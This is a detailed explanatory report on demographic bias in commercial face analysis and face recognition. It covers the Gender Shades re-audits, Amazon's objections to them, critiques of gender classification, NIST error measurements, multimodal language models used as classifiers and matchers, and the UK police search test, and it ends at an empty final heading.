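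Another possible weakness is that Raji and Buolamwini excluded any face that a product failed to detect. A company could therefore lower its error rate by making its software return no result for difficult images. The published percentages allow an estimate of how much this mattered. Amazon's 31.37% matches 85 errors among the benchmark's 271 darker-skinned women, and IBM's 16.97% matches 46, so neither product seems to have missed any of them. Microsoft's 1.52% doesn't match any whole number of errors out of 271, but it does match four out of 263 or 264. Microsoft's software therefore probably failed to detect seven or eight of these women. Counting them as errors would raise its rate to just over 4%, about a fifth of the 2017 figure.

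The companies may also have tuned their products to this one benchmark. Raji and Buolamwini say nobody had shared the portraits with any company before the re-test, but *Gender Shades* described them in enough detail for others to assemble a close copy, as IBM did.

In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) ran a check with different photographs. They collected 20 pictures of each of 80 celebrities, divided equally among darker- and lighter-skinned women and men. In October 2019 they tested products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, which no earlier audit had covered. The tasks included guessing each person's gender and age, and an age guess counted as correct if it was within eight years.

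| Company | Gender: gap between best and worst subgroup | Age: gap between best and worst subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.25 points | 29.47 points |
| Amazon | 0.50 points | 29.10 points |
| Clarifai | 19.10 points | 11.21 points |

With 400 pictures in each subgroup, Microsoft's gender gap amounts to one picture and Amazon's to two. The improvement therefore extended beyond parliamentarians to celebrities, although celebrities are an easy test because their photographs are common online and may have been in the training data. Clarifai's gender gap was nearly as wide as Microsoft's had been before *Gender Shades*, more than a year and a half after the press had made the problem famous.

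The results for age suggest that the companies fixed the task under public scrutiny and left others alone. Microsoft and Amazon were both least accurate at estimating the ages of darker-skinned women, by almost thirty points. Raji and colleagues are right to draw this conclusion cautiously, because nobody had measured the age gap in 2017 and it might have been wider then.

A company may also act before an audit names it. Amazon updated Rekognition in November 2018, two months before Raji and Buolamwini published their audit. By then Amazon was under pressure over its sales to police, and the American Civil Liberties Union had run a test in which Rekognition wrongly matched members of Congress to pictures of arrested people. Publicity probably influenced what the companies fixed and how soon, but there are too few products and dates to separate the effect of being named from the effects of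 general criticism or ordinary product development.

According to Raji and colleagues, IBM's repairs included a new database assembled from photographs on the image-sharing site Flickr. The photographers had allowed free reuse, but neither they nor the people in the pictures had agreed to take part in face recognition research.

### Amazon's objections and the answers to them

Amazon attacked the second audit within a day, whereas Microsoft, IBM and Face++ had not publicly disputed the first. In *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, the general manager of artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, called the paper misleading and made five main objections.

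Wood first objected that Raji and Buolamwini had tested the wrong feature. Rekognition classifies gender as part of its facial analysis, while a separate feature, facial recognition, matches faces. Wood wrote that the two use different technology and training data, and that police use only facial recognition to look for suspects. The think tank ITIF sided with Amazon in *Note to Press* (2019), which accused news organisations of confusing two technologies with similar names.

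Twenty-six researchers replied in an open letter in April 2019. They included Yoshua Bengio, who had just won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at Amazon's cloud business. According to Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition*, they argued that many specialists regard facial recognition as one kind of facial analysis, and that bias in either system is a reason to worry about the other. Their technical reason, VentureBeat reports, was that engineers can train analysis models on data collected for recognition.

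Error rates for guessing gender do not measure error rates in police searches, and some headlines confused the two. But if one company builds both systems, a large failure in the first is a good reason to test the second. Amazon's test did not settle the matter. Wood reported that the company had compared photographs from parliamentary websites with a million other faces and found no false matches at a confidence threshold of 99%, but did not give the number of searches, the results for each group, or the share of true matches that such a strict threshold missed.

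The second objection concerned that threshold. Wood wrote that results are meaningless without a stated confidence level, and that police should use 99%. Raji and Buolamwini had accepted the more likely of the two gender labels, however small the margin. The signatories answered that auditors should test a product as customers use it. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, one of the police forces known to use Rekognition, had admitted that it did not follow Amazon's recommended threshold. IBM's two figures show how much the choice of threshold matters. A fair report based on a strict threshold would also state how many people in each group got no answer.

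Wood also objected that the researchers had used an outdated version. It was outdated by the time they published, because the November update came after their test. That does not make the August result wrong, and customers had been using that version.

For the fourth objection, Wood described a new test of gender classification on 12,000 images, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups. Amazon found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. A test of that size would easily detect a gap of thirty points. If the photographs were comparable, then, the new version was much better, and the celebrity test of October 2019 supports that conclusion. But Wood published no error rates, and the signatories objected that Amazon had sorted people by ethnicity instead of skin type.

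Finally, Wood said that Amazon could not reproduce the study and that the researchers had not taken up its offers to collaborate. In *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, Buolamwini (2019) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Amazon had made "verifiably false claims". The method had been public since her 2017 thesis, and the portraits were available for non-commercial use. She said that IBM and Microsoft could not accept the licence terms but had built comparable collections from the published instructions and obtained comparable results.

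The original portraits are no longer available from their creators. The Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, explains in *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* that European data protection law covers many of the images. It has instead released the products' 2017 outputs, which researchers can use to recheck the old calculations but not to test a new product.

The letter asked Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police until there were laws and safeguards against misuse. Bengio also argued for regulation on commercial grounds. He hoped that common rules would keep "the best-behaving companies" from losing out to the others, according to BloombergQuint's *Amazon Schooled on AI Facial Technology By Turing Award Winner*.

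### Can a face show gender?

All the results so far rest on the assumption that each face has a correct label, male or female, which better software will identify more often. Critics reject this assumption because gender identity is a person's own sense of their gender, which may not match their appearance or the sex on their birth certificate. On this view, a classifier with no errors on the parliamentary portraits has only reproduced the labels that people gave them.

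Os Keyes set out this criticism in *The Misgendering Machines* (2018), a review of 58 research papers on automatic gender recognition. Of these, 55 treated gender as having only two values, 42 as unchangeable, and 35 as something physical. Very few considered transgender people. Keyes argued that software built on these assumptions cannot describe transgender people correctly, and that its spread would exclude them further.

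Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019), in *How Computers See Gender*, tested the criticism on commercial products. They first examined the documentation and output of ten services that analyse faces or label images. They then ran five of the services on 2,450 faces from Instagram, using the gender hashtags that people had put on their own photographs as the correct answers. There were 350 photographs for each of seven hashtags: woman, man, trans woman, trans man, agender, genderqueer and non-binary. The average shares that the face-analysis services labelled correctly were:

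| Group | Labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| Women | 98.3% |
| Men | 97.6% |
| Trans women | 87.3% |
| Trans men | 70.5% |
| Agender, genderqueer and non-binary people | 0% |

The zero follows from the design of the products, which offered no third answer, so more training data could not have changed it. For trans men, "male" was available, but the services still labelled three in ten "female", about as often as Amazon's software had mislabelled darker-skinned women the year before. Instagram users who tag their photographs this way are not a random sample of transgender people, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere, but the 27-point gap between men and trans men is too wide to be explained by chance in sampling.

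Unlike face classifiers, services that give general descriptions of a whole image often returned several gendered terms for one picture. Scheuerman and colleagues also compared the output with people's captions and found that users described their gender in ways that contradicted the assumptions built into the software.

A defender of the technology could reply that the label only estimates how a stranger would see the person. That may be enough for some purposes, such as counting roughly how many men and women walk past a shop, where individual errors do little harm. The defence is weaker when software uses the label to control who may enter a women's changing room or to check an identity document, because anyone mislabelled then has to contest an automated decision about who they are.

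Transgender people can have similar trouble with software that assigns no gender label. Buolamwini told Congress that Uber had suspended the accounts of transgender drivers because its face-matching software did not recognize them in new photographs. One driver reported more than 100 identity checks in 18 months. In May 2019, she told a different House committee that no systematic figures existed for how often face matching fails on transgender or non-binary people.

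Raji and colleagues applied the criticism to their own field. Auditors who ask companies to classify gender equally well for everyone may make the task itself look respectable, even though a correct label can also do harm, for example by exposing someone as transgender. But auditors need to know people's gender to find out whether a product works less well for women. Both concerns can be met if auditors ask participants for their gender and the product does not infer it.

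### Which companies withdrew

In February 2020, Google became the first large company to drop gender labels. It told developers that its Cloud Vision service would tag people in images as "person" instead of "man" or "woman". Google explained that appearance does not reveal gender and that its own principles committed it to avoiding the creation of unfair bias. The change was a concession to critics of gender classification, since Google did not present it as a response to poor accuracy.

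The next withdrawals concerned police use of face recognition. In June 2020, during the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd, IBM left the face recognition market. Amazon stopped police from using Rekognition's face matching for a year, and in 2021 extended the ban until further notice. Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to US police until a federal law regulated it. IBM's departure also ended its gender classifier, but Amazon and Microsoft continued to offer theirs.

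In June 2022, Microsoft announced that its Face service would no longer infer gender, age, emotion, hair or make-up. New customers lost access at once, and existing ones had until 30 June 2023. The company said such predictions could expose people to stereotyping, discrimination or unfair denial of services. Microsoft had the smallest gap of any company in the 2018 re-test, so the gender label it withdrew was already accurate by the standard of *Gender Shades*. Amazon kept its gender label but warns in its documentation that the label describes how a face looks in one image and should not be used to determine anyone's gender identity.

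### Gender classification in 2025 and 2026

Software that guesses gender is still easy to obtain, both in free face-analysis tools and in general AI models. In *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*, Elobaid (2026) tested four models from 2025 that accept text, images, sound and video. Elobaid gave each model 120 images of women and 120 of men, taken from a collection of video recordings, and instructed it to choose a gender from a list.

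| Model | Women labelled correctly | Men labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 94.2% | 99.2% |
| Gemma 3n (Google) | 99.2% | 98.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 Omni (Alibaba) | 94.2% | 97.5% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal (Microsoft) | 93.3% | 97.5% |

Three of the four models did worse on women, but the samples are small. Gemini mislabelled seven women and one man, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The table gives no separate figure for darker-skinned women. A model's accuracy on one set of pictures is evidently a poor predictor of its accuracy on another. On a second collection, Gemini, Gemma and Qwen were right about 94% to 98% of the time, while Phi-4 was right only 48.8% of the time, no better than chance.

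The same models differed far more when guessing gender from a voice. On short recordings from the public Common Voice collection, Qwen was right 88.7% of the time and Gemini 87.5%, but Gemma scored 37.9% and Phi-4 21.9%. Scores below 50% are possible because Elobaid counted a refusal or an unusable answer as an error.

Free face-analysis tools can still fail badly on women. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) tested three of them, DeepFace, InsightFace and FairFace, on artificial faces made by two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. DeepFace labelled at least 98.5% of the men correctly, whatever other attribute the image was meant to show. With the older generator, it correctly labelled 68.7% of "happy" women but only 11.3% of "unhappy" ones. The figures for InsightFace were 84.8% and 28.5%. Part of the drop may come from the generator, which could have drawn unhappy women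 with more masculine faces, but the results suggest that these tools are more likely to label a face as a woman's if it is smiling.

Accuracy also still varies with age and ethnicity. Bahiru and colleagues used balanced training data to narrow the gap between Black and white women, but their classifier labelled only 63.2% of women in their sixties correctly, compared with 85.5% of men of that age. Ngan and Grother had found the same weakness ten years earlier. The direction of the error varied with ethnicity. The version trained on UTKFace tended to label Black faces male, but it mislabelled 29.9% of East Asian men and only 11.8% of East Asian women.

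Elobaid's test also shows that the withdrawals of 2020 and 2022 do little to stop a developer who wants gender labels. The four models failed or refused to answer only in tasks that used sound. When asked about a photograph, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Phi-4 always chose a gender, although both companies had removed that label from their face-analysis services.

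## Face matching and the NIST measurements

Critics of face recognition have often cited audits of gender classifiers. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), all of NIST, objected to this in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* and measured the errors of face matchers directly. NIST has continued to test new matchers.

### How a matcher scores two faces

To make a template, a matcher finds the face, aligns it to a standard position and passes it to a neural network, which turns it into a long list of numbers. Developers train the network on photographs labelled by identity until two pictures of one person produce similar lists and pictures of different people produce different ones. The network can also produce templates for people who were not in the training data, because it isn't built to recognise particular people.

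A second component compares the two templates, a and b. One common measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

s = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 when the two lists are identical and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. Companies convert this result to their own scales. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, slides last updated in December 2025, cautions against reading any of these scores as the probability of a match. Operators normally apply one threshold to everybody, because the system cannot adjust to the person in the photograph.

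### Why the two errors have different causes

False matches can happen even with perfect photographs. NIST traces the gaps between groups to shifted score distributions, meaning that pairs of different people score higher on average in one group than in another.

A small shift in similarity scores can greatly increase the false match rate. Suppose the scores from comparing photos of different people follow a bell curve, and the threshold is four standard deviations above the average. The false match rate is then about 0.00003. If the scores in a second group are higher by 0.6 standard deviations, the same threshold gives a rate of about 0.0003, roughly ten times as high. The same shift would raise a 1% error rate only to about 4%. This may partly explain why false match rates, which are usually tiny, differ between groups by much larger ratios than false non-match rates do.

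The displacement most likely comes from the training data. A network trained on few West African faces does not learn to tell West Africans apart well, so their templates end up close together. According to NIST, another cause is that developers have not trained their algorithms to equalise false match rates across groups.

False non-matches usually happen because the person has aged or one of the pictures is poor. Cameras can make these errors more common in some groups than in others. A camera may underexpose dark skin or wash out fair skin, and one fixed at a single height may photograph very tall or short people at an angle. In a 2022 test by the US Department of Homeland Security, 575 volunteers walked past four camera systems whose pictures went to ten matching systems. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* reports that the department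 attributed about 97% of the errors to the cameras and 3% to the matching systems. One camera system gave better results for darker-skinned than lighter-skinned people with all ten matching systems.

The causes of the two kinds of error overlap somewhat. In the June talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) showed that an image of only 32 by 24 pixels can score highly against the wrong person, and that both kinds of error increase as a face turns away from the camera. NIST says that poor images may widen or narrow the gap in false matches, depending on the algorithm, and that nobody has fully worked out when each happens.

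A group can also have more false matches but fewer false non-matches than another. This happens when all of its scores are higher, including those for two pictures of the same person. Researchers at the Florida Institute of Technology and their collaborators found this pattern for African Americans when they ran four algorithms on mug shots. Grother and colleagues criticise studies such as the one by Klare and colleagues, which hold the false match rate constant for each group, because this hides the larger of the two gaps.

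### The 2019 study

Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from four US government collections: mug shots, visa photographs, portraits from applications for immigration benefits, and border photographs of travellers. The first three mostly met official standards for lighting and pose, but the border photographs did not. Only the mug shots came with a record of race. For the others, the researchers used country of birth as a substitute and limited the analysis to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

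False match rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. In the application portraits, they were highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people born in Eastern Europe. In the mug shots, they were highest for American Indians and also elevated for African Americans and Asians. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men, and children and old people had higher rates than middle-aged people.

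False non-match rates usually varied between groups by a factor of less than three, and the ranking of the groups depended on the photographs. Black people had the lowest rates in the mug shots, but people born in Africa and the Caribbean had higher rates than others in the border pictures. One would expect this reversal if poor photography causes much of the gap. But the mug shot result may instead reflect the time between two pictures, which strongly affects false non-matches and may have differed between groups.

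Several algorithms developed in China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, sometimes lower than for white faces. NIST called this an encouraging sign that more diverse training data may produce fairer results. It is the study's best evidence of such an effect, but it is indirect because NIST did not train any algorithms or examine their training data, and a developer's location is only a rough guide to the faces it used.

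The study was also the first to measure demographic gaps in searches, which the researchers ran on a database of 1.6 million mug shots. Many algorithms returned more false positives for African American women than for other groups, but the researchers could not detect a gap in false positives for some of the most accurate ones. They named the developer Idemia and an algorithm called NEC-3 as examples, and reported that algorithms from Aware, Toshiba, Tevian and Real Networks also had stable false positive rates across groups.

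Differences between algorithms matter as much as differences between groups. False non-match rates ranged from below 0.5% to above 10% across algorithms, and accurate algorithms tended to have smaller gaps between groups because they made fewer errors of any kind. For this reason, Grother and colleagues chose not to average their results over algorithms and advised operators to "know their algorithm".

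### Turning many rates into one number

NIST's table for verification covers five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes, which makes fifty false match rates for each algorithm. To compare algorithms, NIST reduces these rates to a few summary measures. Suppose an algorithm is tested on three groups and has false match rates of 0.00001, 0.00003 and 0.0003. The last column shows what happens if the lowest rate falls to 0.000001 and the other two stay the same.

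| Measure | Original rates | After the best rate improves |
|---|---|---|
| Worst minus best | 0.00029 | 0.000299 |
| Worst divided by best | 30 | 300 |
| Worst divided by geometric mean | 6.7 | 14.4 |
| Worst divided by arithmetic mean | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.57 | 0.60 |

The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average, here about 0.000113. The geometric mean is the cube root of the product of the three rates, about 0.000045. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, is 0 when all groups have the same rate and approaches 1 when one group out of many has nearly all the false matches.

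In the example, the worst-to-best ratio rises tenfold although nobody is worse off. Dividing the worst rate by the arithmetic mean can instead understate a large gap, because the worst rate also raises the mean. With three groups, the result can never exceed three. Dividing by the geometric mean is a compromise because it takes every group into account without letting the worst one dominate. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reports that NIST found no measure perfectly suited to the task and treated this ratio as the leading candidate. According to NIST, an international standard published in 2024 requires both this ratio and the Gini coefficient.

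None of the relative measures shows how high the false match rates are. An algorithm with a false match rate of 1% for every group would get a perfect result, although each group's rate would be at least 33 times its rate under the original algorithm in the table. The measures also don't show which group has the highest rate.

### From one comparison to a whole database

A search multiplies the opportunities for error, as the formula 1 − (1 − FMR)^N describes, where FMR is the false match rate and N the number of faces in the database. For the same three rates, it gives these chances of at least one false match when everyone in the database belongs to the same group as the person searched for:

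| False match rate | 1,000 faces | 10,000 faces | 100,000 faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.00003 | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.0003 | 26% | 95% | almost 100% |

Real databases contain several groups, and most false matches occur within a group. The number of false positives therefore depends on who is in the database, who is searched for and how often members of each group are falsely matched with one another. NIST illustrates this with an invented database of 20,000 women and 80,000 men, in which the false match rate is 0.00001 between women and 0.0000001 between men. A search for a woman who is not in the database returns a false positive about 18% of the time, compared with 0.8% for a man, even though the database contains four times as many men.

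The number of false alarms also depends on the volume of searches. Grother gives the example of a casino that checks 10,000 visitors a day against a list of 500 known cheats. Even at a false match rate of one in a million, the casino should expect five false alarms a day.

NIST warns that search algorithms of two designs do not follow this formula. One design adjusts each score based on all the other scores in the search. If a face resembles many people in the database, this can lower all of those scores, so that no single candidate stands out. The other design links the templates of similar faces in a network beforehand and follows those links during a search, which avoids most of the comparisons. With either design, the false positive rate may hardly increase as the database grows. The algorithms with stable false positive rates in 2019 also had this property, which suggests that techniques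 for handling large databases may also narrow demographic gaps.

The formula is also irrelevant when police have the system return a fixed number of candidates, such as fifty, whatever their scores. Every search for someone who is not in the database then produces false candidates, so the false positive rate is 100% for all groups. Grother and colleagues conclude that differences between groups in the algorithm's false positive rate do not matter in this case, and that the result depends on the people who review the list. But some groups may still appear at the top of these lists more often than others, as NPL found in Britain.

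### The results of 2025 and 2026

In its December 2025 slides, NIST says that the leading algorithms are very accurate but that their errors are still generally unevenly distributed. The main example is innovatrics_011, an algorithm that the Slovak company Innovatrics submitted in March 2023. At a single threshold, its false match rate was about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. The highest rate is more than 200 times the lowest. Searching for a Nigerian woman over 65 in a database of only 50 others from the same group would have an even chance of producing a false match, by the search formula. For a similar search among 50 of the Polish men, the chance would be 0.3%.

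The contrast appears in more than one product. Verihubs, which sells identity checks, cites a similar pair of figures from NIST's 2022 report on summary measures: 1 in 25,000 for Polish men aged 35 to 50 and about 1 in 35 for Nigerian women aged 65 and over.

NIST also tests searches directly, using a database of about 350,000 people photographed at the US border. It searches the database with higher-quality application portraits of people from Eastern Europe, West Africa, South Asia and East Asia. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2% of searches for East European women who are not in the database return a false positive. It highlights cases in which the false positive rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women and 19 times as high for West African women.

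These ratios partly reflect the make-up of the database, which contains 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 East European women and 10,675 West African women. Dividing each rate by the group's size gives a fairer comparison of the algorithm's ability to tell people apart. The ratio for East Asian women then falls to about 60, and the ratio for West African women rises to between 50 and 60. In another case on the same slides, no group's false positive rate was more than three times that of East European women.

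In Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms*, the French company says that Idemia-009 had nearly identical false match rates across groups in NIST's 2022 table and was the fairest of the 100 most accurate algorithms. Paravision's *Benchmarked performance for your peace of mind* claims the lowest worst-case false match rate in the June 2023 table "by a substantial margin". Both companies chose the measure and the date that suited them. Idemia's claim is more credible than most because NIST found no detectable gap in its search algorithm in 2019, and NPL's British test in 2025 also gave it good results.

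A highly accurate algorithm can still treat groups of people unequally. In 2026, Grother gave the example of an algorithm that the Chinese company CloudWalk submitted in December 2020. It was among the most accurate, and its false match rates were low for Chinese faces but varied widely with age, sex and country of birth.

False non-matches have become rare in good conditions. Grother added a 2004 portrait of himself to a database of 12 million other people, and ten current algorithms ranked it first even when the search picture showed him in full profile. The largest remaining gap is between age groups. Clearview AI's algorithm of February 2024 failed to find 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men when the stored picture had been taken ten years earlier, in their early teens. It did best on people who were between 30 and 60 in the stored picture.

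Critics have faulted NIST for using better photographs than those in real use. The objection is fair for false non-matches, since poor photographs increase them. It is weaker for false matches, because NIST finds large demographic gaps even with good portraits.

### Small rates and old software

Companies that sell face recognition reply that these gaps are large ratios of very small numbers. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* cites an algorithm from the 2019 study with a false match rate of 0.1% for Black women and 0.025% for Black men. These are 10 and 2.5 times the rate for white men, but none of the three rates exceeds one in a thousand. Only four of the 116 algorithms tested on mug shots had a false match rate above 1% for any group. The association also argues that bias cannot be inherent in the technology if the best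 algorithms have no detectable gap, and that the FBI and US border control buy from companies that make such algorithms.

The reply is largely right about verification. A traveller at a passport gate is compared with one photograph, and a false match harms that traveller only if an impostor is using their passport. The reply is much weaker for searches. When a face is searched against a database of 1,000 people from the same group, the association's own figures imply a false positive in 9.5% of searches for white men, 22% for Black men and 63% for Black women. An operator would choose a stricter threshold for searches, which would lower all three figures but might not make them equal.

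The association also questions some of the highest rates. One of the most accurate algorithms had a false match rate of about 1% for people born in Somalia and 0.07% for people born in neighbouring Ethiopia, and the association suspects faulty labels or different photographic conditions. The suspicion is reasonable, since Grother lists one person recorded under two identities as a known source of error. In that case the software correctly matches the pictures, but the test counts a false match. Such errors could explain an outlier like Somalia, but they could hardly explain a pattern that recurs across many African and Asian countries and hundreds of algorithms.

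The argument from the best algorithms is sound only for agencies that use them. NIST tests prototypes that companies choose to submit, and agencies may run a different algorithm or keep an old version for years. To show how much the version matters, Grother compared two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Algorithms submitted by Idemia in 2024 and Paravision in 2025 matched them easily. A 2014 algorithm from Cogent failed to match them, giving the pair a score that 48% of pairs of different people would equal or exceed.

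Hardly anyone outside an agency can check which case applies. The Bipartisan Policy Center found in 2023 that no independent body publishes tests of these systems across the places where they operate. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission banned the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years, after finding that its system had produced thousands of false positives. Later cases contradict the association's claim that US police had used the technology for more than a decade without a known mistaken arrest.

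### Ways to narrow the gap

The obvious remedy for false matches is to train algorithms on more varied faces, with the explicit aim of equal false match rates. Only developers can do this. Grother and colleagues also suggest research into features fine enough to tell twins apart, and into combining the face with the iris. They considered and rejected giving each person an individual threshold.

An operator can raise the threshold until the group with the most false matches has an acceptable rate, as NIST recommends. In the bell curve example, raising the threshold by 0.6 standard deviations reduces the second group's rate from about 0.0003 to 0.00003. The first group's rate falls proportionally more, to about 0.000002. The absolute gap shrinks to a tenth of its former size, while the ratio grows from about 10 to 15. Both groups have fewer false matches, but an auditor who looked only at the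 ratio would report that the system had become less fair. The higher threshold also makes the system miss more true matches.

Most remedies for false non-matches are outside the algorithm: better lighting, cameras that adjust to a person's height and skin tone, and a second attempt when the first fails. Before a system goes live, an operator can also run a large batch of searches offline and count the false positives in each demographic group.

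### Language models as face matchers

General AI models that accept images can also compare faces, although most were not designed for it. In *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026) tested nine open models with two to eight billion parameters. They showed each model two faces, asked it to rate from 0 to 100 how likely it was that both were the same person, and used the answer as the similarity score. They left one model out of the analysis because it gave only two different answers.

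The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the false match rate equals the false non-match rate. On IJB-C, a collection with many pictures of each person, it ranged from 5.1% for FaceLLM-8B, the only model tested that was trained specifically on faces, to 33.7% for Qwen2-VL-2B. On RFW, which has fewer pictures per person and equal numbers of African, Asian, Indian and white faces, FaceLLM-8B's rate rose to 29.5% and the weakest models were close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Even a 5% false match rate would make these models useless for searches, since searching a database of 50 people would produce at least one false match more than 90% of the time.

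The pattern of bias differed from the one NIST found. On IJB-C, white people had the highest equal error rate in five of the eight remaining models. The two results are compatible because NIST measures false matches at one threshold for everybody, while each group's equal error rate is measured at that group's own threshold. The samples were small. FaceLLM-8B's false match rates differed by two percentage points between the best and worst ethnic groups, but the test included only 670 comparisons between African faces, and many of those were of the same person. The standard error for that group is therefore probably more than one point.

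The study's most useful finding is that an inaccurate system can look fair. Qwen2-VL-2B performed more equally across ethnic groups than FaceLLM-8B, as measured by the Gini coefficient, because it was wrong about a third of the time for every group. Öztürk and colleagues conclude that no current model of this kind approaches the accuracy of dedicated face matchers. Their evidence supports this only for small open models, since they did not test the much larger commercial ones.

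### Estimating age

Age estimation uses a single photograph and does not identify anybody. Websites and shops use it to keep children away from products and content meant for adults, so an error either lets a child through or turns an adult away. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) sets out NIST's method, and NIST has repeatedly added new algorithms since. One measure is the mean absolute error, the average number of years by which estimates are too high or too low. Another is based on the "Challenge 25" rule, under which a shop asks for proof of age from anyone who looks younger than 25. Here, a false positive is a person aged 14 to 17 whose estimated age is over 25.

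Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that average errors and gaps between groups were both falling among the newest algorithms in May 2026. The German company Dermalog had the lowest false positive rate in the Challenge 25 test, at 1.7%. Innovatrics, whose face matcher had uneven results, reduced its mean absolute error in age estimation to below 3.5 years for East African men and women.

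Even the leading algorithms show a gap between the sexes. The Onfido algorithm from the American company Entrust wrongly failed 6.0% of women who were old enough to pass the age check, the lowest false negative rate for women so far in NIST's tests. For men the rate was 12.8%, the second lowest but still about twice the rate for women.

The mean absolute error can also hide a difference between groups because it ignores whether guesses are too high or too low. If software guesses three years too high for one group and three years too low for another, both have an error of three years, but more children pass as adults in the first group and more adults have to prove their age in the second. Hanaoka and colleagues therefore also publish each group's average signed error, which shows whether guesses are too high or too low on average.

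## How the match threshold changes the gap in UK police searches

NIST tests the algorithms that companies submit, whereas NPL has tested the software that British police forces use to search the Police National Database. That software is version 5.5 of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan. The database holds about 19 million custody images, photographs of people police have detained. Forces run about 25,000 face searches on it each month, according to the government's *Summary* (2025) of the test. Police chiefs raised the software's match threshold in 2024 because of NPL's findings, then reversed the decision a month later.

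### Volunteers and custody images

The 401 volunteers came from agencies for actors and extras and from the Police Cadets, a youth organisation. They stated their own gender and ethnicity, with 168 identifying as white, 111 as Black, 98 as Asian and 24 as mixed or other. Each sat for a custody-style portrait, and most of the other pictures were smartphone photographs, snapshots from an ordinary camera and selfies. NPL added about 180,000 real custody images from the Metropolitan Police, roughly 30,000 for each sex in each of three ethnic groups.

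The database contained a portrait of the volunteer in 3,513 searches but not in another 3,914, so anyone the software returned in the second set was the wrong person. The six groups were equally large, so no group had more false matches simply because the database held more people like them.

The volunteers' pictures were generally sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. Police usually search with stills from CCTV, phones, dashcams and doorbells, which are often worse. The error rates were therefore measured under favourable conditions.

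With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, and its results were near-perfect for every group. Once the operator sets a threshold, error rates differ between groups, and the size of the gaps depends on how strict the threshold is.

| Threshold | Right person found: Asian | Black | White | False positives: Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
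| 0.90 | 97.9% | 86.9% | 91.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 99.2% | 96.8% | 96.9% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.7% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% |
| 0.75 | 100% | 99.5% | 99.1% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 2.4% |
| 0.70 | 100% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% |

At a threshold of 0.90, the gap is entirely in missed matches. The software missed 17% of Black men and 1% of Asian men. As the threshold falls, that gap almost disappears and a gap in false positives appears. At 0.70, searches for Black women who were not in the database returned a match 71.6% of the time, compared with 8.4% for white men.

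On these photographs, a threshold of 0.85 looks like a good compromise. At that threshold, the software found at least 96.8% of people in each ethnic group, and the highest false positive rate was 1.2%, for Black women. NPL considered the differences in false positives not statistically significant.

### One search behind a very large ratio

The difference between the false positive rates for Black and white people falls from 39 percentage points at a threshold of 0.70 to 5.5 at 0.80, while the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate grows from about 4 to about 138. At 0.85 the ratio is undefined because the rate for white people is zero.

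The ratio of 138 appears to depend on a single search. NPL calculates a false positive rate for each volunteer and averages those rates over the group. If only one of n volunteers has any false positives, at a rate of x, the average and its standard error are both exactly x/n. At a threshold of 0.80, the white rate and its standard error are both 0.04%, so all the false positives probably came from one of the 168 white volunteers, and the size of the rate suggests a single search. The ratio would be infinite without that false positive and about 70 with one more like it.

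The statement in the Guardian's coverage that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women depends on the same search. The rate for Black women, 9.9% at a threshold of 0.80, is much more certain. Its standard error is 2.6 percentage points, so the true figure is probably between 5% and 15%. The evidence for a large gap is strong even though the ratio is uncertain.

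### From 180,000 faces to 19 million

The real database is about 105 times as large as the one in the test. At a match threshold of 0.85, the overall false positive rate in the test was 0.2%. Under the search formula, that rate would rise to about 19% with the real database.

The increase would differ between groups, because most false matches are between people of the same sex and ethnicity. In the arrest figures that NPL cites, 69% of the people arrested were white men and 1% were Black women. If the images in the national database follow those proportions, it contains about 13 million images of white men, more than 400 times as many as the test did, but only about six times as many images of Black women as the test did. At a threshold of 0.75, the false positive rate would then rise from 1.6% to over 99% for white men and from 38.5% to about 96% for Black women.

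That calculation is rough because it treats all false matches as occurring within a group, and NPL did not test whether Cognitec's searches follow the formula at that scale. But it shows why a balanced database is the right way to compare how well the software tells people apart, but a poor way to predict how many false candidates each group will have in practice.

### What counts as equitable

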